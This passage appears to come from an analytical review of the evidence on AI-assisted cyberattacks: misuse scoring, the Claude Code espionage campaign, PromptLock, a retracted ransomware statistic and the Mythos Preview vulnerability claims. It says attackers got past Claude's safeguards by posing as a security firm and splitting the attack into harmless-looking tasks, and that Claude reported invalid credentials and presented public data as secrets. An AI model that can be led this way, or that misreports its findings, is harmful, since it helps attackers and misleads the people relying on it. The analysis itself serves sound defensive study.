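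Some of the findings probably partly reflect how the team built the score. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. But an investigator judging potential consequences would naturally give more points to somebody who is already inside a victim's network. The team checked for this kind of circularity in the case of technical skill. After they removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining parts was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. They describe no similar check for movement through a network.

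The scoring gives the most points for using programming interfaces and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, yet accounts that used only the chat window scored about the same overall. They must have earned more points in other categories. Perhaps a chat-only account had to do something unusually worrying before anyone investigated it.

### More dangerous attackers or better detectors?

The most quotable result is that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. With hundreds of accounts, chance probably doesn't explain the rise. A change in which accounts Anthropic caught is a much more plausible explanation, as this example shows.

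| All figures invented | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers using the service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers using the service | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk attackers caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Higher-risk attackers caught | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

The attackers in the example are the same in both halves, but the company gets better at catching the dangerous ones. That change alone reproduces Anthropic's figures almost exactly.

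Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a shift in what people asked for. Techniques for finding user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. This is some evidence of a real change, but better detection of work inside networks would have produced the same shift.

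Anthropic discovered a large espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, roughly halfway through the study period, and improved its cyber classifiers in response. Accounts from the second half were therefore screened differently from those in the first. If Anthropic still has the older logs, it could run its current detectors over them to see how much of the rise remains.

The number of attackers using AI may well be growing, as the team also concluded, but a set of accounts chosen for the quality of their records is a poor basis for counting attackers.

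### The espionage campaign

The group behind that campaign got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. It stood out because an AI agent carried out one stage after another, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes in detail the intrusion that came close to refuting the judgement by Mirsky and colleagues about autonomous agents. Anthropic attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers built a harness around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. They told Claude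 that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing and approving. The person therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time spent on that stage. But time is a poor measure of their share of the work, because an hour of automated scanning is hardly comparable to a minute spent deciding whether to break in.

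The percentage also leaves out the work of building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and later co-wrote the analysis of the 832 accounts, said people had built it and called this the hardest part of the system, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the system. That comparison is more useful than the percentage, although it is one person's estimate and nobody could test it.

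Claude also sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Two details in the early accounts were wrong. Anthropic first announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is perhaps a thousand times slower. CyberScoop reported at the start of its article that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

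### What outsiders could not check

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as file signatures or server addresses that other defenders can look for on their own systems. Anthropic's report lacked them, which was the main complaint in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government had publicly confirmed that link.

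Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had sharing agreements with, but did not want to make them public. On attribution, Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups and that the targets matched the interests of China's security ministry. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had further evidence it could not disclose.

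The reply is only a partial answer, because private sharing helps the recipients defend themselves but everyone else still has to take the account on trust. Public indicators could have confirmed that somebody broke in, but not whether Claude or a person did the work, since a standard scanning tool leaves much the same traces either way. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had made things up. Answering those questions would require prompts, code samples and a record of failures.

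Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques is a weaker objection, because Anthropic had itself said that the attackers relied on common tools, and its claim was about who or what operated them.

The company has since become more open. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators of compromise. One case concerns Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European targets. Microsoft had published its own report in July on the group's method of theft and malware delivery. This is much better evidence than one company's word, since Microsoft doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs. However, the evidence for how much of the work AI did in that case still comes mainly from Anthropic's own observations.

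### Blind spots in a company's logs

Records like Anthropic's are good evidence that a particular use occurred, but they are not a representative sample of attackers. The September report warns that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

A company sees only the activity on its own service. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, reports that one operator used both Claude Code and ChatGPT in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026. Neither provider would have had a full record of the operation in its logs. Attackers who download a model leave nothing in any provider's logs. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American service, and suggested to CyberScoop that the group may have wanted to be noticed. If Saade is right, the best-documented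 case of AI espionage was unusually visible.

A company can miss a lot of misuse even on its own service. In one of the September cases, criminals stole a victim's API key (the code that lets its software use an AI service) and ran attacks with it for about three weeks. Those requests would have looked like they came from a legitimate customer. Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and noted that they have extra safeguards. The safeguards may explain this finding, but how reassuring it is depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse.

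The September report defines uplift as the extra harm caused with AI compared with the harm without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Logs show only what happened with AI, so investigators have to estimate from experience what the attacker would have done without it, as Klein did with the team of ten. Sometimes the difference may be close to zero. CSIS describes LAMEHUG, malware in which Russian state hackers embedded an AI model. The security company CrowdStrike judged that the model did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated, but the case still counts as AI use.

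This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues were cautious about using threat reports to attribute trends in attacks to AI. CSIS adds that AI may make it harder to identify attackers, because generated text and code lack the habits of language and style that analysts use to recognise people.

### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. (Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.) The program used an open-weight OpenAI model on the local machine to write its malicious scripts as it ran. OpenAI's logs would not have shown criminals using such a program, so the find seemed to provide some of the scarce direct evidence that company records miss.

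ESET (2025) had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for antivirus programs to examine. ESET said in the announcement that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack, and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. PromptLock did not yet seem to have a function for destroying data. In a press release on 27 August, ESET again called it a proof of concept.

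Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, dropped the caveat within a day, reporting on 27 August that ESET had found the program "in the wild", a phrase security people normally use for malware circulating among real victims.

The program came from New York University, where doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack by itself. They called it "Ransomware 3.0". The confusion arose because the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, as reported in iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

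On 3 September, ESET added a note to its announcement saying that the researchers behind the study had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but it stood by the description "first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That description is defensible if "ransomware" means a program able to lock up files for a ransom, but most readers would probably take the word to mean a program that somebody had used to do so.

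Some of the corrections were inaccurate too. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* got the origin right but reported that ESET had announced a discovery in the wild, which ESET's own text contradicts. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, dates the correction to two days after ESET's announcement. ESET's public note came eight days after the announcement, though the firm may have heard privately before then.

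PromptLock also has an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, a public collection of events which the OECD compiles from news reports. The entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), clearly describes a research project that harmed nobody. The listing is legitimate because the monitor covers hazards as well as incidents. But a researcher who downloads the entries and counts those that mention ransomware will include this case, even though it involved no criminal or victim.

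### Where the 80% came from

The PromptLock error arose when other people shortened an honest description, but the second error was in the original source. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April 2025, stated that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school, Sloan, and the other two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

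The paper counts 2,811 ransomware attacks and links 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Those 2,272 are all the attacks by eight criminal groups that the team had labelled as AI users, and nobody had checked each attack for signs of AI. If a group had once used a chatbot to polish an email, all its attacks for the year would count.

The total has a problem of its own, which becomes clear when the paper's two tables of groups are put side by side.

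| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled? | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | – |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page on AI attacks expected in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | – |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
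| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's analysis of the group's use of AI |

The ten groups' figures add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's total for all recorded ransomware attacks, so that total leaves out attacks by any other group. The 80% is eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks in a single year, although the paper presents it as covering 2023 and 2024. The second table describes all ten groups as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%.

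The evidence for the labels is thin. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the four groups with US government advisories account for 75% of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks, and that none of those advisories mentions AI. The source for Akira appears from its title to be a warning about what the group might do in 2025, so it can hardly show what the group did in 2024.

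The evidence of AI use is stronger for two groups. CSIS reports that FunkSec acknowledged using AI to write some of its code, and that leaked chats show members of Black Basta discussing the use of ChatGPT for phishing messages. Together they made 263 of the 2,811 attacks, or about 9%. This figure shows how much the headline depended on the labels, but it doesn't estimate the true share of attacks that used AI. Nobody knows that share, because other groups may have used AI without saying so and these two may not have used it every time.

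The paper also mixes research demonstrations with real attacks. Its account of how attackers use AI includes BlackMamba, DeepLocker and EyeSpy, which were all demonstrations by security researchers. The paper's own reference for EyeSpy has "Proof-of-concept" in the title. The paper also calls WannaCry, the 2017 worm, an "AI-powered" attack. It cites the review by Schröer and colleagues to support the claim that AI is reshaping the threat landscape, but that review mainly described what was possible.

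### Withdrawal without a correction

The wording got stronger as others repeated the claim, but this had begun in the paper itself, where "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors" in the body became "AI-Driven" in the title. On 11 September, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that AI had "powered" the attacks, and assured readers that the statistic was not theoretical but came from comprehensive, real-world data.

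Security researchers noticed the paper in late October. Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that almost all the major groups used AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, about six months after its date.

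Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that the team was working on an updated version. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. The second point undermines the first, because without a measurement there is little basis for saying whether or how fast the use of AI is increasing.

The critics' case was strong, but some coverage added weak evidence to it. TechRadar and Techzine both mentioned that Google's AI search summary had contradicted the 80% figure. These summaries draw on web pages, which by then may have included the critics' own posts, so the summary adds little to what Beaumont had already said.

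MIT Sloan also rewrote its article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, opens with a note that the editors removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The editors didn't mention the 80% figure in the note or say that it was wrong, so a reader who came back to check it would learn only that it was gone.

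### One observation, many sources

In September 2025, somebody collecting evidence of AI-powered ransomware could have found ESET's announcement, the New York University study, several news stories and an entry in the OECD's monitor. These apparently separate sources all describe one prototype. The same person could have added the working paper as statistical support and Sivesind's article as confirmation of the statistic. None of this evidence would have included an attack in which anyone had observed AI being used.

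Publications can repeat genuine cases in the same way. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 also appears in the international safety report of February 2026 and in the analysis of June 2026. Anthropic also supplied eleven months of the misuse data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. All four publications draw on Anthropic's logs. That is no reason to doubt the campaign, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence for it.

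Before counting an incident report as new evidence, a reader can ask who the victim was, and who observed the AI and how. PromptLock had no victim. The 80% figure is based on labelling the attackers as AI users, which doesn't show that anyone observed AI in each attack. CSIS cites a CrowdStrike figure that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. That wording also describes the attackers, so the figure could include attacks in which they did not use AI. CSIS cautions that most of the attacks relied on existing methods.

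Taking a paper offline also doesn't correct or remove the articles that repeated it. For instance, Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* presented the 80% figure as a "shocking statistic" revealed by recent research.

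## Checking a company's claim from public evidence: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, a much larger claim than its account of the espionage campaign. It gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so most people who wanted to check the claim couldn't run the model.

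*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities but describes only a few, because over 99% of what Anthropic had found was still unpatched. For some of the others, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Any change to the document would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic releases it, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. *Mythos*, a reply to sceptics from the software security company Semgrep, cites these hashes as a reason to take the claim seriously. The hashes commit Anthropic to specific findings but don't show how many false leads it had to discard.

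Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That is a good result for the reports they saw, but Anthropic had first used another run of the model to filter out weak reports, so the 89% does not measure the accuracy of the raw output. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that this problem affects the whole announcement, because outsiders cannot tell whether the showcased examples are representative without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

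### Two skills in one claim

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. It separated Anthropic's claim into one about finding vulnerabilities and one about building exploits. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender repairing the software often needs only the first. A model could also improve a lot at one and very little at the other. Much of the public argument had confused the two, with one side citing exploits and the other citing how easily older models could recognise a flaw.

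Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, but that the size of its advance in finding vulnerabilities was unclear.

### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

Plenty of test results existed for exploits, but different organisations had tested different models on different tasks, and no single benchmark covered them all. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into the Cyber ECI, the index it later used to estimate how far open-weight models lag.

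The method resembles the one behind the British and American institutes' chart of Kimi K3, but its formula uses a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty to predict the model's score on the whole benchmark rather than its chance of solving one task.

Epoch AI first adjusted some of the scores. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether an attacker can run any code they choose, but its makers estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 real vulnerabilities allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. That figure was a guess, but any ceiling of 50% or more gave nearly the same results.

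The last step was to turn a model's score into time. The index had been rising along a roughly straight line since early 2025, so:

months ahead = (model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) / trend's rise per month

If the trend rose 1.5 points a month (an invented figure) and a new model scored 10.5 points above it, the model would be seven months ahead. The actual estimate for Mythos Preview was also seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was two to three months, with an interval of 1 to 5.

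The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above the trend, so the evidence for a jump is fairly strong. The size of the jump is much less certain. The two models' intervals also overlap slightly, so the gap between them could be small.

The index also depends partly on companies' own tests. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tasks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own collection of 405 attacked programs from the Ethereum blockchain. Mythos Preview's perfect score there is based on Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Anyone could refit the index without SCONE-Bench to see how much it matters. AISI's independent results make it unlikely that the whole lead comes from Anthropic's choice of tests.

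Anthropic's most striking figure comes from comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, relays a security researcher's objection that the attack built on Opus's discoveries and required common security features to be off. Both points make the 181 exploits weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary user's browser. They matter less to the comparison, as long as Opus 4.6 had the same advantages.

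*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of measurements from the company and describes the improvement as a "step-change". It appeared too late for the index, and Epoch AI was also unsure what the highest achievable score was. The paper supports the original claim, but it comes from the same company.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

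In early May, Mythos Preview's lead seemed to have disappeared. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and beat it on a range of hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, although Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to catch up.

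Part of the explanation is that some early tests, including AISI's, used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners had received the stronger version, which later doubled AISI's count of complete attacks. People who said in May that the two companies were level had read their evidence correctly, but that evidence came from the earlier checkpoint.

Saturated benchmarks also hid the difference. Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and another has 5. On an easy benchmark of difficulty 0, the formula gives them scores of 95% and 99%, which most readers would consider about equal. On a benchmark of difficulty 5, they score 12% and 50%.

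CyberGym was close to this state. It gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks it only to crash the program, so it doesn't test finding flaws or most of the work of building an exploit. Newport cited Anthropic's scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and judged the difference to be solid incremental progress, though the same scores mean that the failure rate fell by half, from 33% to 17%. Epoch AI used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. In June an update to OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported the score and described the model as rivalling Mythos. But about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve fairly, and Epoch AI suspected that the benchmark had even less room for improvement than this implies.

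### More skill or more searching?

No comparable index was possible for finding vulnerabilities, because every public benchmark of that skill was saturated. The closest test was a private one run by Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, did so 61.5% of the time. Epoch AI instead used public records to count the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations, drawing on companies that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

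The timing fits Anthropic's claim very well. But the partners also received up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. A large increase in searching would have produced more findings even with an older model.

| All figures invented, except the size of the rise | Typical month in 2025 | May 2026, if only the model improved | May 2026, if only spending rose |
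|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on searching | $1 million | $1 million | $3.62 million |
| Serious flaws found per $1 million | 100 | 362 | 100 |
| Serious flaws found | 100 | 362 | 362 |

The public record contains only the bottom row of the table. The truth is probably a mixture. Spending alone would have to rise by more than the table suggests, because searchers usually find the easy flaws first, but a rise of that size is quite possible with up to $100 million available.

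Firefox's developers had built an AI search system before they got Mythos Preview, so the browser's security fixes can be used to partly separate the model's effect from the system's. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin roughly compared the number of fixes each month. There were about 25 a month in 2025 and about 65 in February and March 2026, when the system ran on Opus 4.6. In April there were 423, of which 271 came from the system running Mythos Preview. Wiblin concluded that the system and the model had both made a large difference. This is better evidence than the total for 21 organisations, because the first increase happened without the new model. But the developers may also have searched much harder in April, so it doesn't settle how much the model contributed.

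The partners' accounts were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. But it had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so the 75 can't all count as evidence for Mythos Preview. The partners had received free credits, and Epoch AI cautioned against treating them as neutral.

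The evidence on false alarms was mixed. Epoch AI thought that fewer false alarms might be one of Mythos Preview's main advantages, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a flaw is real. Cloudflare reported few false alarms. About 30% of Palo Alto's findings were false at first, but the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Cisco wrote that the claims of frontier models in general were "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". The testing company XBOW found Mythos Preview extremely good at auditing source code but less good at confirming that an exploit worked.

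### One flaw in curl

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says he was promised access to the model but never got it. Someone else ran the search on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, which was of low severity. Epoch AI described the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counted only three and classed the fourth as a bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any errors. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but he acknowledged that curl was only one project and that the model might do much better on others.

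There was good reason to expect few findings, because other AI tools had already searched curl. Their searches had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Epoch AI inferred that these tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview could otherwise have found, and that AI was therefore already very good at finding bugs.

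Later events make that inference harder to accept, at least if it means that little remained to find.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at curl |
|---|---|
| 6 May | The search with Mythos Preview leads to one confirmed vulnerability |
| Late May | Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities await publication, a project record |
| June | A new release fixes 18 |
| October | A new release is due to fix 22, one of them of high severity |
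| November | The total confirmed for the year reaches 81 |

These figures come from Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and two later posts about the June release, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some of the later flaws may have been in new code, but SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one of the 18 dated from 2001, so it was already in the program when Mythos Preview searched it.

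Sceptics can reasonably say that other people and tools found flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. The security company AISLE found six of the 18. But a single search is a poor measure of what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, and Stenberg's post gives no comparable figure for curl. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, one of which the curl team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Mythos Preview had also found one confirmed vulnerability in curl.

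AISLE credited Stenberg's post with prompting the searches that led to the record. The post may have helped, but Stenberg dates the surge in good reports to about March, before Anthropic's announcement. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. The curl figures therefore have the same problem as the count for 21 organisations, since people were searching much harder than the year before.

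They also depend on what a project calls a vulnerability. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and curl's team confirmed five. It classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, having recently decided to be stricter about the least serious cases. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service used, so this is weak evidence about Mythos Preview itself.

### What the small models were asked

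AISLE also produced the sceptics' most widely repeated experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller and cheaper models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it.

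Fort gave the models the faulty function by itself, with background information and sometimes a hint about what to consider, so they didn't have to find the code. They also had no tools and did not build or run an exploit. Fort states these limits and argues that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way before calling the model.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. Fort tested seven models on the repaired code and published the results. The models raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs, and three of them did so every time. Those three explained the original flaw mostly correctly, but their answer of "vulnerable" didn't distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. If a model raised false alarms at the overall rate across 10,000 sound functions, someone would have to dismiss about 6,800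 of them. The real rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks unusually similar to faulty code, but it would have to be far lower for the model to be usable on its own.

Two other companies tried versions of the test closer to a real search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with no hints. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but used an open-source harness in which the model divided the file into sections and then examined each one.

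| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty function, with context and some hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No model fully; GPT-5.4 partly, in 2 of 8 runs | No model fully; Qwen 3.6 partly, in 1 of 8 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, in a harness | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
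| Anthropic | The whole project, in a harness | Mythos Preview found it | Mythos Preview found it, during about 1,000 runs |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's, so the harness probably mattered a great deal. Vidoc's result is the better argument for the sceptics, because it shows that models already on sale could find at least some of the showcased flaws without hints about the flaws themselves. But both models Vidoc tested got only partial results on two other showcased cases, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc also knew which file to search, and it did not attempt Anthropic's full exploit. Semgrep adds that rediscovering a famous flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one, and that Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in developing exploits.

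Sceptical commentators sometimes made AISLE's experiment look like more evidence than it was. Newport listed it twice, once as a finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face and once as Fort's. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort.

In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, however, Mythos Preview came 15th of 17 systems at finding known cases of a common web flaw that lets a user open other people's records. It ranked behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run. The ranking is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different procedure and ran it in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, but it fits Fort's view that a model's skill varies widely from one security task to another.

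Almost everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell products that would be worth less if a single restricted model could do everything, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that one can. The published prompts and results are therefore more useful than the companies' conclusions.

### No visible disaster

Another sceptical argument was that if the publicly available GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, the predicted wave of attacks should already have begun. It had not begun by June, so the fears seemed exaggerated.

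The first premise came largely from tests of the early version. Wiblin listed other explanations for the apparent lack of disasters: the safeguards on public models may be working, most break-ins may remain undetected, and criminals may be slow to change their habits. Mythos Preview may also have been far ahead of every model on public sale, in which case nobody should have expected disasters from the other models.

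How much two quiet months should change someone's confidence in Anthropic's claim depends on how likely that quiet was if the claim was true and if it was exaggerated. Suppose a person gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks two quiet months had a 70% chance if it was true and a 95% chance if it was exaggerated. Their confidence should then fall to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%. These probabilities are invented, but the drop is large only if a real advance would almost certainly have caused a visible disaster within weeks.

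The curl project illustrates how little we can conclude from an absence of attacks. By June it had published a total of 206 vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek reported that nobody had publicly documented a successful real-world attack using any of them.

There was some evidence of misuse. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a reply to the sceptics, cites a Google report that an attacker had used an exploit developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw. This one case shows that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are or whether the attacker needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

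The argument has some force against the most alarming predictions. In April, Wiblin told viewers about "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, because a model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system can't necessarily combine enough of them to break in. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought that the public response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. Both of his opinions can be true, and they fit the public evidence better than dismissing the model as hype or predicting catastrophe.

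### The comparison that was missing

By June, public evidence had established that Mythos Preview was well above the trend in building exploits, though not by exactly how much. It had also shown that earlier models could find serious vulnerabilities, so that ability was not new with Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic could say how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find than an older model with the same harness and budget.

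A fairly simple trial would have answered this. Researchers could give Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same ten software projects and the same budget for each. The maintainers would then judge every report, including those a company would normally filter out, without knowing which model had written it. That would measure how many real flaws each model finds per dollar and the false-alarm rate that Schneier on Security asked for. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. At that price, testing three models on ten projects would cost at most $600,000, or 0.6% of the credits promised to partners, although the maintainers' time would be an extra and possibly larger expense.

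Existing records could also have helped. If the partners had published their monthly spending on AI searches and which model found each flaw, Epoch AI could have adjusted its counts. Figures for similar organisations without access to Mythos Preview would have shown how much the numbers were rising anyway.

The original comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5 on 9 June, two days before Epoch AI's review. GPT-6 Astra matched Mythos on Booz Allen's index in September, and by December even an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had roughly matched Mythos 5. Counting from the April version, the lower end of Anthropic's estimate of a 6 to 18 month lead therefore looks about right. The question about discovery is still open, but researchers could run the same trial on today's models, and the answer would be more useful.

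## Combining methods and keeping a study current

Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits came from four sets of tests, one of them Anthropic's own. People tend to trust a conclusion more when several studies reach it, and how much more they should trust it depends on whether the studies could all have made the same mistake. Psychologists and epidemiologists were working on this problem decades before anyone tested a language model.

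### Agreement between similar tests

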